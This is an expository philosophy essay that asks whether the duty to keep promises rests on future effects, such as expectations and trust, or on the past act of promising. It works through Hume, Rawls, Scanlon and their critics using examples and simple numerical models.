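# Why Promises Bind: Future Expectations and Trust, or the Past Act of Promising

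## The question and its terms

A promise is an undertaking that one person, the promisor, gives to another, the promisee, to do something or to refrain from doing it. Hardly anyone doubts that people ought in general to keep their promises, but moral philosophers have long disagreed about why. They disagree largely about whether the reason lies in the future or the past. On some accounts, the reason is what breaking the promise would cause, such as disappointed expectations, wasted plans and weaker trust, while on others it is the fact that the promisor promised.

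Suppose a driver promises a friend a lift home from a party, then decides she would rather travel alone and leaves without him. Most people would say that she has wronged him. He faces a long walk, he may have turned down another lift, and he will trust her less in future. Besides these effects, he also seems to have a complaint simply because she said she would take him and didn't. The dispute is over whether that complaint matters apart from the effects.

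### What a promise is

In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) compares a promise with a prediction and a statement of intention. If the driver merely predicts that she will take her friend home, she must be sincere, have decent grounds, and warn him if the prediction starts to look wrong. If she tells him that she intends to take him, her duties are much the same. If she promises, a timely warning no longer releases her, because she owes him the lift itself. She can also deliberately avoid promising by saying, "I've decided to take you, so plan on it, but I'm not promising." This gives him every reason to count on her without obliging her to take him. Owens concludes that a promisor must intend to take on the obligation and must communicate that intention. She need not intend to perform, since a lying promise also binds. The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah disagreed that she must intend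 to take on the obligation. He thought it enough that others could reasonably read her behaviour as expressing an intention to bind herself.

Promissory obligations have some features that most other duties lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out that they are voluntary, since nobody has to promise, and that the promisor owes them only to the promisee, whereas everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm. The promisee can also cancel them. If the friend says he would rather walk, he releases the driver from her obligation, but a bystander who said the same on his behalf would not. Hobbes inferred from this power of release that nobody can be bound by a promise to himself, since he could release himself whenever he liked.

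A weightier consideration can also override a promise. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by staying away. He should stay away, but the promise still counts. He will feel some compunction, and he owes it to his friend to make up for breaking the promise in some way. Ross called this a "prima facie" duty and apologised for the phrase, because it suggests a mere first appearance when he meant something real. Philosophers now usually say "pro tanto" for a real obligation that a weightier consideration can override. One can accept all of this without deciding why promises bind. *A plethora of promises*, which seeks the account most congenial to utilitarianism, starts from the same picture of a promisor who deliberately limits what she may do and gives the promisee grounds to hold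 her accountable.

### Hume's puzzle

Hume gives the classic statement of why it is hard to explain how saying some words could create an obligation, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He looks for the act of mind that might produce the obligation. He argues that it can't be a resolution to perform, because a resolution alone never obliges anyone. It can't be a desire to perform, because people bind themselves to do things they openly dislike. It can't be willing the act itself, because the will works only on present actions and a promise concerns a future one. The remaining candidate is willing the obligation, which Hume thinks is absurd. On his theory of morals, people have an obligation to do something when neglecting it displeases us in a certain way. A new obligation would therefore require a new sentiment, and nobody can produce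 a sentiment by deciding to.

Hume also has a version of the argument for those who reject that theory of morals. If morality consisted in relations between things that reason could discover, a new duty would require a new relation, and so some change in the things. Yet a promise supposedly creates its duty by will alone, "without the least change in any part of the universe". He compares promising to transubstantiation, the doctrine that a priest's words and intention turn bread into the body of Christ. He concludes that promises are a human invention. People such as two farmers with harvests a day apart need some way to rely on each other, so they adopt a form of words that makes speakers risk losing others' trust if they break their word. Self-interest first obliges them to keep their promises, and moral feeling develops later.

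A promise normally does change something. The friend now believes that he has a lift, and stops looking for another. It is easy to reply to Hume if the obligation rests on such changes, but a reply is still needed if it rests on the promise itself.

### Four accounts

On the practice account, promises bind because there is a useful or fair social practice of keeping them. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, distinguishes a version that appeals to the practice's benefits from one that appeals to fairness, which requires people to follow the practice's rules. On the fairness version, the driver who breaks her word benefits from the practice but leaves others to maintain it.

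On the expectation account, the driver wrongs her friend directly, because she led him to expect a lift and then left without him. Defenders of the account disagree about how he must have responded. Some require only that he felt assured, while others require that he relied on her in his plans or trusted her.

Act consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Liberman (2020) explains in *Consequentialism and Promises* that, on this view, promisors must keep their promises because, and only to the extent that, meeting the promisee's expectations leads to better results than disappointing them. Rule consequentialists instead hold that the right act is the one that follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best outcome.

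According to the past-act account, the driver used a power to give her friend a right to the lift, and she must take him because he has that right. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said that the promisee gains temporary authority over the promisor's will in the matter. Later defenders, including Joseph Raz and Owens, disagree about which human interest makes the power worth having.

These accounts overlap. Many early expectation theorists, such as Bentham and Sidgwick, were consequentialists, but Scanlon, who also holds an expectation account, is not.

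### What "reduces to" can mean

People who say that the duty to keep promises "reduces to" its effects may be talking about the promisor's motive, the ground of her obligation, or the justification for having promises at all. These can differ, and much of the literature is easier to follow if we keep them separate.

The motive is the reason on which the promisor acts. Ross thought it plain that an ordinary man who keeps a promise from duty "thinks in fact much more of the past than of the future". This is probably right as psychology, but a consequentialist can agree with it, because the driver's motive for waiting doesn't settle why she ought to wait. Liberman describes an argument by Alastair Norcross that someone with a firm, uncalculating habit of keeping promises may do more good over a lifetime than someone who works out the effects each time.

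The ground is whatever makes the act obligatory, whether or not she thinks of it, and the real conflict between the accounts is about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, classic utilitarians hold that a past promise matters only indirectly, through the unhappiness that breaking it will cause. This kind of reason is forward-looking because it rests only on what the act will bring about, whereas Ross's is backward-looking because it rests on something already done, whatever follows from the act.

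What justifies the practice of promising, or the power to promise, is a separate question from what makes a particular promise binding. Someone can justify the practice by its future effects and still hold that a particular promise binds because of the past act of making it. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, illustrates this kind of distinction with a son's questions about prison. If the son asks why a particular man went to jail yesterday, the answer is that the man robbed a bank. If he asks why people put other people in jail at all, the answer is that it keeps everyone safe. A judge can therefore justify a sentence by the past crime without contradicting a legislator who justifies punishment by its future effects.

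Rawls treats promises in the same way. The practice is valuable because it lets people commit themselves to future actions and coordinate their plans. It can do so only if promisors give up the freedom to reconsider each promise on its general merits. So within the practice, Rawls writes, "The promisor is bound because he promised". The practice allows a promisor to plead that keeping her word would have had extremely severe consequences, but not that breaking it was slightly better on the whole. A child who offered the second excuse would show that he had not yet learned what a promise is.

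If Rawls is right, showing that promising exists for its benefits does not settle what grounds the driver's obligation. Defenders of the past-act account often justify the power to promise by the interests it serves, and that justification does not settle the question either.

### Matched futures

We can test claims about what grounds the obligation by comparing two situations that differ only in whether a person made a promise. She has the same options in both, and each option would lead to the same future in either situation, including what everyone will believe and feel. If her obligation differs between the two situations, it does not depend on the future alone.

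The futures of the two situations have to match very closely. If the friend remembers a promise in one situation and not in the other, he will feel betrayed in the first and merely unlucky in the second, so the futures differ. In the strictest pair, both he and the driver clearly remember her promising, but in one of the two situations they are both mistaken, perhaps because they have mixed up two parties. If only the future counts, she must owe him the lift in both situations or in neither. On the past-act account, she owes it only where she really promised. In the other situation she honestly believes she owes it, and nobody could blame her for acting on that belief, but Ross rightly separates what a person ought to do from what we should excuse her for doing on the evidence she had.

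A difference in obligation would not by itself prove the past-act account. Some expectation theorists care about how the expectation arose, which is also a fact about the past, and Scanlon's principle applies only where the promisor deliberately produced the expectation. If the obligation is the same in both situations, both may involve some other reason to give the lift, such as the friend being stranded in the snow. The useful cases are ones where the promisor would owe nothing without the promise.

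Consequentialists have two answers. One is that real futures never match so exactly. Keeping a promise strengthens people's confidence in promises and breaking one weakens it, and Sidgwick thought this harm so great that in ordinary cases scarcely any advantage could outweigh it. Ross replied with an example. Suppose keeping a promise would bring 1,000 units of good to the promisee, and breaking it would bring 1,001 to someone else. Add *x* for the confidence that keeping it would build, and subtract *y* for the confidence that breaking it would destroy. Keeping it then scores 1,000 + *x* and breaking it 1,001 − *y*, so the consequentialist can recommend keeping it. But we can raise the benefit of breaking it to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is as small as we like. After the loss of *y*, breaking it scores 1,000 + *x* + *z*, and the consequentialist must recommend it even though the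 advantage is only *z*. Ross doubted that anyone thinks about promises in this way.

Ross might have added that he would not need the two futures to be alike in every detail for this reply, since for a consequentialist it is enough that they are equal in value.

Liberman doubts that our intuitions about such abstract numbers are reliable, so she offers a more concrete case. Two strangers, Alyssa and Brendan, sit for hours on a stranded plane, and he gets her to promise to post a one-star review of the airline. He will never find out whether she does, nobody else heard her, one more review won't affect the airline, and she breaks casual promises so readily that another breach won't change her habits. Writing the review would take a few annoying minutes. Liberman thinks that Alyssa has at least a weak obligation to write it, but grants that intuitions are unclear when so little is at stake.

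The other answer is to accept that the cases match and deny that the obligation differs. Peter Singer says that when the theory really conflicts with an ordinary conviction, a genuine act utilitarian will give up the conviction and keep the theory. Matched cases can't refute someone who holds this view, but they show that she has to accept that Alyssa's promise, as such, gives no reason at all to keep it.

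### State utility and history utility

Utility functions from decision theory can express the contrast. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A state utility scores only present and future states of the world, however they came about, while a history utility scores whole courses of events, including past acts.

The driver first promises (*p*) or does not (*n*), then gives the lift (*g*) or drives off (*d*). Suppose that giving the lift leads to state *G* and driving off leads to state *D*, whether or not she promised, and that driving off has slightly better effects. The state utility *U* gives *U*(*G*) = 10 and *U*(*D*) = 11. The history utility *V* uses the same numbers but subtracts an amount *b* when she breaks a promise.

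| Course of events | State utility *U* | History utility *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, then lift (*p*, *g*) | 10 | 10 |
| Promise, then drive off (*p*, *d*) | 11 | 11 − *b* |
| No promise, then lift (*n*, *g*) | 10 | 10 |
| No promise, then drive off (*n*, *d*) | 11 | 11 |

*U* favours driving off in both situations. *V* favours driving off if she made no promise, and giving the lift if she made one, provided that *b* is greater than 1. No choice of numbers for *U* could reproduce this, because (*p*, *d*) and (*n*, *d*) end in the same state and *U* assigns each state a single number. Any state utility, however, can be written as a history utility that doesn't depend on the past.

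A finite *b* also makes the obligation pro tanto. With *b* = 5, breaking the promise scores 6, and giving the lift scores higher. But if driving off at once would let her get an injured stranger to hospital, and this adds 20, breaking the promise scores 26 and she should go. Release can be treated as a further event in the history, after which *V* no longer subtracts *b*.

The example assumes that the promise leaves no trace in the present, which is almost never true. The driver needs at least a memory of the promise to know whether she made it. If there is a memory or written record, the present states differ, and a state utility can score driving off lower when the record shows a promise. But it would score driving off just as low if the record were false.

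## Hume's two farmers: promises that sustain a practice

If promises are a human invention, as Hume concluded, we need to know why people invented them and why the invention should oblige anyone. Hume explains this with two neighbouring farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs help with his harvest, so both would gain by harvesting the first field together today and the second tomorrow. But neither feels any kindness for the other, and both know it. The second farmer expects that if he helps today, his neighbour won't help him tomorrow. So he doesn't help, his neighbour then has no reason to help him, and both lose their harvests.

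The farmers already respect each other's property and can trade by consent, but people can hand over only things that are present and particular, and tomorrow's labour is neither. Hume also thinks moralists and politicians have no hope of making the farmers less selfish. They can only teach people to satisfy their selfishness in a more roundabout way, so that a farmer helps a neighbour he doesn't care about because he expects help in return.

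Friends go on doing each other favours without any such arrangement. According to Hume, people invented the words "I promise" to distinguish self-interested dealings from these favours. Someone who says them expresses a resolution to do something, and accepts that nobody will trust him again if he fails to do it.

### What a farmer loses by breaking his word

Hume gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much the threat of lost trust can achieve. Suppose a day's help costs the helper 1 and is worth 3 to the farmer who receives it. In a season when both help, each gains 3 − 1 = 2. Now take the farmer who received help today and promised to return it tomorrow. If he breaks the promise he saves 1, but his neighbour never trusts him again and he loses 2 in every later season. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to next season's gains compared with this season's.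 The season after that has weight *d*², and so on, so his total loss is

2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d*/(1 − *d*).

Keeping the promise is in his interest if this loss is at least 1, that is, if *d* is at least 1/3. If *d* is 1/2, he saves 1 by breaking his promise and loses 2. If *d* is 1/4, he loses only 2/3, so he does better by breaking it. He might have a low *d* because he is impatient, or because he may well die or move away before the next harvest.

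If both farmers know which season is the last, neither has future help to lose in it, so whoever is helped first does better by breaking his promise to help in return. The other farmer can foresee this and will refuse to help first. Neither then has anything to lose by breaking a promise in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Other neighbours may prevent this if they hear about broken promises and refuse to deal with the people who break them. A farmer's interest in keeping his promises then depends on how widely the news spreads.

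It also fails when the breach is secret. Suppose the farmer promises to repay his neighbour by guarding the cut corn overnight, which again costs him 1. If he goes to bed instead, the neighbour finds out only with probability *q*, so the farmer's expected loss is 2*qd*/(1 − *d*). With *d* at 1/2 this is 2*q*, and keeping the promise is in his interest only if the chance of discovery is at least one half. If there is no chance of discovery, he has no interest in keeping it, however patient he is.

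This part of Hume's account is entirely forward-looking. Suppose the neighbour is sure that the farmer promised to help, but has misremembered. The farmer would lose just as much trust by staying at home as if he had really promised, so his interest in helping would be the same.

### Hume's second step

In Hume's account, a moral feeling later joins self-interest as a motive for keeping promises. He traces this feeling to the public interest, education and the efforts of politicians. People come to disapprove of broken promises much as they disapprove of theft. A farmer raised with this attitude will think badly of himself for sleeping when he should have been guarding the corn, even if his neighbour never finds out.

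The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims that practice theorists often conflate. The first is that promises could not exist without a social practice, and the second is that the practice gives them their moral force. Hume accepts only the first. He thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of how we feel about it, as with every other wrong. Hobbes holds roughly the reverse. He thinks a person can make a promise by an act of will, transferring a right to someone else, but that it binds him only where a state can punish him for breaking it.

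So Hume's second step is only partly forward-looking. The benefits of the practice helped to produce the feeling, but we disapprove of the broken promise itself, whether or not it does any harm. A critic may ask whether a farmer in his last season has a good reason to keep his word, or has merely grown up disliking breaking it. On Hume's theory of morals, there is little more to say than that people have this feeling and society is better off for it, and many philosophers have wanted a fuller answer.

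Hume also argues that the detailed rules about which promises bind suggest that promising is a human invention. A dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon money for a cure has to pay, but a man who promises money to a robber doesn't, though fear moved both. Hume thinks we feel so differently about the two cases only because our feelings rest on public interest and convenience. I doubt this is his best evidence, since the robber caused the danger and the surgeon didn't, which seems enough to explain the difference.

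### Rawls on practices and fairness

Rawls kept Hume's idea of a practice but gave a different reason for following its rules. *Two Concepts of Rules* contrasts a summary view of rules with a practice view. On the summary view, a rule records how similar cases have turned out when people judged each one by its consequences, so anyone may set it aside when a new case looks different. On the practice view, the rules come first and define the actions that fall under them. Nobody can hit a home run without the game of baseball, and on this view nobody can promise without a practice of promising. The rules also limit the excuses a promisor can give, just as a chess player can't defend a move by saying that the game would be better with different rules.

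This explains which excuses the practice allows, but not why anyone has a moral duty to follow it. A chess player who makes an illegal move breaks a rule but may do nothing immoral. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) treats the rule of promising as a mere convention, which is roughly that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless some recognised excuse applies. He derives the moral duty from a separate principle of fairness, which requires a person to do his part under the rules of an institution if it is just and he has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. The people who follow the rules have restricted their own freedom, and anyone who enjoyed the benefits without doing the same would be taking advantage of them.

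The farmer who promised to return a day's help has used the practice in this way. Without his promise, his neighbour would not have gone first. He wanted to be under an obligation, and wanted his neighbour to know it, so that he could get the help. He therefore owes the day's work. On Rawls's view, he would owe nothing if he had said the words in his sleep or under threat, because a just practice would not count them as a promise.

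On this account, the farmer's duty comes from his past use of the practice, so it is the same in the last season as in the first, whether or not anyone will find out. If his neighbour misremembers a promise he never made, the farmer has not used the practice, and the principle of fairness gives him no duty to help. Rawls does appeal to future benefits in his case for *adopting* the principle, but they are not the farmer's reason for helping. Rawls argues that people choosing principles for their society, without knowing their own place in it, would want this one because it makes cooperation easier.

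Robert Nozick objected that the principle of fairness would impose duties on people who never agreed to anything. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* (2014) recounts his example, in which 365 neighbours take turns running a public address system for a day each. You enjoy the broadcasts and think them worth a day's work, but you never signed up. Nozick denies that you must take your turn, and most people would probably agree. The objection is much weaker against promises, because Rawls requires a person to have accepted the benefits voluntarily. People can avoid making promises much more easily than they can avoid hearing a loudspeaker.

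### The damage one breach does

Ross argued that breaking a promise certainly harms the promisor's reputation, but that it's unclear whether it harms the practice of promising enough to explain why we take promises so seriously. This seems right, since if the driver who promised her friend a lift leaves without him, people will go on making and believing promises as before.

How much this matters depends on the version of the practice account. Liberman (2020) contrasts Hume, for whom a breach is bad because it damages our own reputations, with Rawls, for whom it means free-riding on a valuable practice. On either version, a single breach can be bad even if it doesn't weaken promising in general. Hume's farmer risks losing help with his own future harvests if he breaks his word. People can also free-ride without doing noticeable harm. Someone who rides a half-empty train without a ticket may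 cost the railway nothing, but he leaves the other passengers to pay for a service he also uses.

Ross's objection does succeed against anyone who says that we must keep our promises *because* breaking them would weaken the practice. Rawls knew of only one utilitarian who had used that argument. The objection may also be a problem for Murphy (2025), a more recent defender of Hume. In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, he says that the benefits of a practice give us reason to welcome it, to support it rather than undermine it, and perhaps to hold rule-breakers to account. He denies that these benefits are enough to make its rules moral rules. If the farmer's only reason to guard the corn were to support the practice, that reason would be very weak on a night when nobody was watching.

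### Whom the breaker wrongs

A more serious objection is that the practice account misidentifies whom a broken promise wrongs. If the farmer stays at home, he seems to wrong the neighbour whose corn is rotting. But Rawls says that people normally owe their obligations to those who cooperate in maintaining the practice, which would mean everyone who keeps promises. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* illustrates the problem with two cases: I promise you that I will take you to the shop tomorrow, or I promise your sister that I will take you. I have to do the same thing in both cases, and if I don't, I free-ride on the same practice. Yet I wrong you in the first case and your sister in the second. The principle of fairness, as Rawls applies it to promises, doesn't explain this difference.

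Murphy accepts this consequence. He grants that, according to common sense, a promisor owes performance to the promisee, and says that a practice theorist must deny it. He thinks this explains much of the resistance to Hume, but that the most popular alternative is worse. On that alternative, developed by Joseph Raz, people have a moral power to bind themselves, whether or not any social practice gives it to them, because it is desirable that they have it. Murphy objects that it doesn't follow that people have a power just because it would be good if they did. A dean can suspend students if the university's rules say so, even if it would be better to leave the decision to a committee.

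Murphy also argues that the two parties' interests alone don't always make the power desirable. He reworks Hume's example with farmers named Bert and Kurt. On Sunday they agree that Kurt will help Bert on Monday and Bert will help Kurt on Tuesday. Later that day Kurt learns that his nephew can help him on Tuesday, so he calls off the deal. Bert has had no chance to make other arrangements in the meantime, and apart from some disappointment he is no worse off than he was that morning. Kurt saves a day's work. We can add that they will never meet again, so neither has future cooperation to lose. Murphy concludes that holding Kurt to his word would not be good for both of them, and that any case for doing so must appeal to the wider benefits of people generally accepting that promises bind.

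This is a good argument if Bert's only interests are in his harvest and his feelings. Owens would say that Bert has still lost the authority to decide whether Kurt comes on Monday, because Kurt told him the deal was off instead of asking to be released. The example therefore supports Murphy only if people have no interest in that authority for its own sake, and Murphy doesn't show this by pointing out that Bert loses no labour. Rawls's principle may also bind Kurt, since he made a promise under a just practice before he changed his mind.

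Other practice theorists try to show that the promisee has a special claim. Kolodny and Wallace propose a hybrid view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it uses the practice to explain the obligation and the promisee's expectations to explain why he is the one wronged. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* stays closer to Rawls. It starts from the fact that participants in a practice both benefit from it and contribute to it. They owe compliance because they benefit, and they have a claim to the benefits the rules assign them because they contribute. All contributors share the general benefit of having promises available, so each has a claim that promisors follow the rules. But the rules entitle only the promisee to rely on a particular promise. A third party can't rely on it in the same way, because the promisee might release the promisor at any time. If Adolphus promises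 to take Lionel to the shop, a stranger can at most demand that Adolphus follow the rules of promising, while Lionel can demand the trip.

This explains the difference between you and your sister, but it makes the promisee's claim depend on his own record of keeping promises. Suppose the driver's friend has never kept a promise. He has contributed nothing to the practice, so on this account he seems to have no claim to the lift. I think he would still have a complaint if she drove off without him.

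Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, objects to deriving the duty from the proper use of a convention. She argues that people need the power to promise in order to have close relationships on terms of equal respect, and that philosophers have wrongly treated promises between strangers as the standard case. This objection applies especially to Hume, who thought that people invented promises for those who don't care about each other. A practice theorist can answer that breaking a promise treats the promisee as someone who doesn't deserve what the rules give everyone else, and that this hurts more coming from a friend. That explains why the breach is worse between friends, but it doesn't address Shiffrin's claim that the friendship itself depends on being able to make such commitments.

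A simpler way to explain the promisee's claim is that the practice lets the promisor give him a right. *A Practical Theory of Promising* (2016) holds that a promise transfers a right to a future action from one person to the other, and that the transfer depends on a social norm. Hart had similarly described promising in *The Concept of Law* as the use of a power that existing rules confer. On this view, a farmer who breaks his promise wrongs his neighbour in particular, because he gave the right to him, whatever the neighbour's own record of keeping promises. This is close to the past-act account. The remaining disagreement is over whether two people could create such a right without a practice of promising.

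## Scanlon's two strangers: promises without a shared practice

Two hunters who have never met stand on opposite banks of a river. The first hunter's spear has landed near the second, and the second's boomerang has landed near the first. The first leads the second to believe that he will throw back the boomerang if the second throws back the spear first. When the spear arrives, the first hunter picks it up and walks off without returning the boomerang.

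Scanlon tells this story in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks the spearman has wronged the stranger even though, as *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (Pomona College course notes, 2023) points out, the two men share no convention and nobody has promised anything. So the spearman can't be free-riding on a practice, and he has no reputation among strangers to lose. Scanlon concludes that we can wrong someone directly by disappointing expectations we gave him, and he explains broken promises in the same way.

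A follower of Hume could agree that the spearman behaved badly, because he got his spear back by a trick and people can disapprove of tricks without a practice of promising. To bring the story closer to a broken promise, suppose that he intended to return the boomerang but changed his mind once he had his spear. He has then deceived nobody, but he still seems to wrong the other stranger. Scanlon needs a principle that covers this case too.

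### From manipulation to fidelity

In Scanlon's general theory of morality, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. He proposes four principles about the expectations we give other people, and only the last requires us to do what we led someone to expect.

Principle M forbids a kind of manipulation. As Lee states it in *Scanlon's Principle M*, it applies when A wants B to do something that B is free to do or not, and would otherwise not do. A may not get B to do it by leading him to expect something in return if A does not intend to give it and can foresee that B will suffer a significant loss. The principle condemns the original spearman, but not the one who changed his mind, because he intended at first to return the boomerang.

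Principle D requires us to take due care not to lead people to form reasonable but false expectations about what we will do, if they are likely to lose significantly by relying on them. A driver breaks this principle if she says she'll leave a party around midnight without having thought about when she will leave, knowing that a friend may skip the last bus because of what she said.

Under Principle L, which concerns preventing loss, if we have deliberately or carelessly led someone to expect something, we must take reasonable steps to stop him from losing by it. We can warn him in time, compensate him, or do what he expects. The spearman who changed his mind can no longer give a useful warning, so he must either compensate the stranger or throw back the boomerang, which is much easier.

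These three principles protect people from loss, but Scanlon thinks promises do more. In his Guilty Secret case, a colleague named Harold asks you to promise never to reveal an old indiscretion of his. You don't think it is anything to be embarrassed about, but you promise. Harold is about to move far away, will do nothing differently because of your promise, and will never be able to hold you to it. If you later tell the story at a dinner party, he loses nothing by having relied on you, so you have not violated M, D or L. Yet you seem to have wronged him. Scanlon infers that the main value of a promise is the assurance it gives, whether or not the promisee makes any plans around it.

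Encarnacion (2016), in *Contract, From Promise to Commodity*, doubts that one case can show this. Harold wants people not to know his secret, and he has that interest whether or not anyone gives him an assurance. Scanlon largely agrees about what Harold wants. As Thomsen (2011) explains in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, Scanlon thinks we value assurance partly for peace of mind but mainly because we want the promised thing to happen. This makes it harder to say what the promise added, since Harold wanted your silence before you promised, and telling the story would have frustrated that wish just as much. Scanlon can't start from the claim that the promise entitled Harold to your silence, because that entitlement is what he wants to explain.

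His explanation is Principle F, the principle of fidelity. For the driver who tells her friend that she will take him home, its conditions are:

1. She voluntarily and intentionally leads him to expect a lift, unless he agrees to go without one.
2. She knows that he wants to be assured of it.
3. She is trying to give him this assurance, and has good reason to believe that she has succeeded.
4. He knows that she has these beliefs and intentions.
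5. She intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. He knows that she has this knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, she must give him the lift unless he consents to her not doing so or she has some special justification. The first condition leaves out expectations she raises by accident. The second leaves out threats, since people don't want to be assured that a threat will be carried out. The last three require everything to be in the open, so the principle doesn't apply if she plants hints and he merely guesses what she intends. Thomsen quotes a later version in which Scanlon adds that she must be free of objectionable constraint and must understand her situation, or at least be able to.

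The word "promise" appears nowhere in these conditions. Scanlon regards promising as a particular way of meeting them, in which the driver assures her friend by showing that she knows it would be wrong to let him down. He defends the principle by comparing burdens. People have strong reasons to want a way to get assurance from each other. A driver who doesn't want to be bound need only add that she may change her mind, which is a small burden. So Scanlon thinks nobody could reasonably reject the principle.

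Unlike Rawls's appeal to fairness, Scanlon's account also explains why the driver wrongs her friend in particular. He is the one she led to expect a lift, and only he can consent to her not giving it.

### Warning, compensation or the lift

Expectation theorists disagree about what a promisor owes. Suppose this time that the friend came to the party by bicycle, and that a lift home is worth 50 more to him than cycling. Because the driver has promised him a lift, he has paid 10 to leave the bicycle in a locked garage overnight. He can still fetch it, but the 10 is not refundable. The table shows how much better or worse off he ends up than if she had never promised and he had cycled home.

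| What the driver does | The friend's net gain |
|---|---|
| Warns him now that she won't take him | −10 |
| Warns him and pays him 10 | 0 |
| Warns him and pays him 50 | 40 |
| Gives him the lift | 40 |

Under Principle L, a warning would have been enough before he paid for the garage. Now she also owes him the 10, so that he loses nothing by having relied on her. Principle F requires her to give him the lift. She may ask him to accept 50 instead, and he may gladly agree, but she can't make that choice for him.

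Contract lawyers face a similar choice. Encarnacion describes how the legal scholar Charles Fried wanted contract law to follow the morality of promises. Fried argued that someone who breaks a contract should pay what the other side would have gained from it, which would be 50 for the lift. Several critics replied that Fried's own theory called for an order to perform, because a promisor undertakes to do the thing, not to choose between doing it and paying.

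Judith Jarvis Thomson makes reliance central. On her definition of giving one's word, quoted in Roth's *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* (2016), the speaker asserts something and thereby invites the hearer to rely on its truth, and the hearer accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes her view to be that a promisor wrongs the promisee only if the promisee suffers some loss. In that case the driver could apparently put things right with 10. On Friedrich and Southwood's reading in *Promises and Trust* (2011), the obligation instead arises as soon as the friend accepts the invitation, before he has spent anything. But they doubt that an invitation to rely can support a duty as strict as a promisor's.

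Friedrich and Southwood imagine two prisoners on death row, each of whom needs the other's help to escape. Each invites the other to rely on him, knowing that self-interest will keep them both to the plan. Before either has acted, one changes his mind and says so. Friedrich and Southwood think this ends his obligation, whereas a promisor who gives a warning remains bound. The example is less clear than they suggest, because if the prisoners had shaken hands on the plan, many people would say they had a deal and one was backing out of it.

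Friedrich and Southwood hold that a promisor invites the promisee to *trust* her. To trust someone to do something, in their sense, is to have a certain faith in her character with respect to that action, and to have something at stake in it. Expecting her to do it out of fear or greed is not enough. Their main example is Albert, who has been unfaithful to his wife Berta and promises to be faithful from now on. He couldn't honor her trust by warning her of his next affair or making it up to her afterwards, because either would prove that her trust was misplaced. So on the trust view, as on Scanlon's, the driver owes her friend the lift.

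On Scanlon's view, the duty arises only if the friend comes to expect the lift, while on the trust view he need only accept an invitation to trust, or perhaps not reject it. If Berta tells Albert that she isn't convinced but will give him one last chance, Friedrich and Southwood say that she has accepted his invitation without being assured of anything, and that he is still bound.

### The circle

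A promise is supposed to assure the friend by showing him that the driver would be wrong not to take him home. But according to Principle F, she would be wrong not to take him only if he expects her to. He expects the lift because she has a duty to give it, and she has that duty because he expects it. Several philosophers had made this complaint about expectation accounts before Scanlon wrote, and he discusses it himself. The best-known version is by Kolodny and Wallace (2003), in *Promises and Practices Revisited*. In the driver's case their argument runs as follows:

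1. If Principle F is to assure the friend that she will take him, it must first oblige her to take him.
2. It obliges her only if its first condition holds, so that she has led him to expect the lift.
3. That condition holds only if he already expects the lift.
4. So before Principle F can assure him of the lift, something else must.

Scanlon answers that the friend has a reason to expect the lift that doesn't depend on Principle F. The driver conveys that she takes seriously the wrong of misleading people about her intentions, so her friend can infer that she wouldn't say she was going to take him unless she meant to. Once he expects the lift, the principle applies. Thomsen reports that three sets of critics, including Kolodny and Wallace, think this is the wrong kind of assurance. It concerns what the driver intends now. If she changes her mind tomorrow, she will not have misled him today,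 but he wanted a promise to give him some protection against her changing her mind.

On Kolodny and Wallace's hybrid view, the social practice of promising supplies the missing assurance. People have a duty to do their part in a just and useful practice, so the friend has grounds to expect the lift before Principle F applies. Once he expects it, the principle adds a duty owed to him in particular, which gives him stronger grounds to expect her to keep her promise.

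The hybrid gives up Scanlon's original ambition, since two strangers at a river have no practice to start from. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, thinks it also has its own, worse circularity. If a promise binds only where a practice of keeping promises already exists, the first promises bound nobody. The people who kept them must have wrongly believed they were obligated to, and the practice arose from that mistake. Hume has an answer, because his farmers could begin keeping their word out of self-interest, without any mistake. Kolodny and Wallace can't easily use this answer, since, as van Roojen points out, they define the practice as one in which people signal that they keep their word *because* they recognise a moral obligation to do so.

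Van Roojen also denies that Scanlon's circle is vicious. Principle F doesn't require the expectation to come before the obligation. Both can arise together, provided that the friend has a respectable reason for his belief and isn't just believing what suits him.

Van Roojen describes driving a rented truck from New Jersey to Nebraska while his partner Jennifer followed in a car. They lost each other some way past his parents' house in Illinois, and they had no mobile phones. They both called his parents, about five minutes apart. Calling made sense for each of them only if the other was going to call, and each had reason to expect the other to call only because it made sense. The economist Thomas Schelling found the same pattern when he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station. Nobody thinks these people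 reasoned badly, although each relied on a belief about what the other would believe.

In both examples, people started from something obvious. Van Roojen says a promisee needs only a weak initial reason for confidence, and the promisor can supply it by announcing her intention, since people are generally expected to be truthful. The friend then has some confidence that he will get the lift. Principle F gives the driver a reason not to disappoint him, which makes the friend more confident, and so on. If both people can see where this reasoning leads, they may go straight to its conclusion.

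Van Roojen gives no figures, but a simple model shows what his reply depends on. Let *c* be the friend's confidence that he will get the lift, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the driver's announcement alone justifies a confidence of 0.5, and that her duty under Principle F, which is stronger the more firmly he expects the lift, adds 0.4*c*. Starting from 0.5, his confidence rises to 0.7, then to 0.78, and settles where

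*c* = 0.5 + 0.4*c*, that is, where *c* = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

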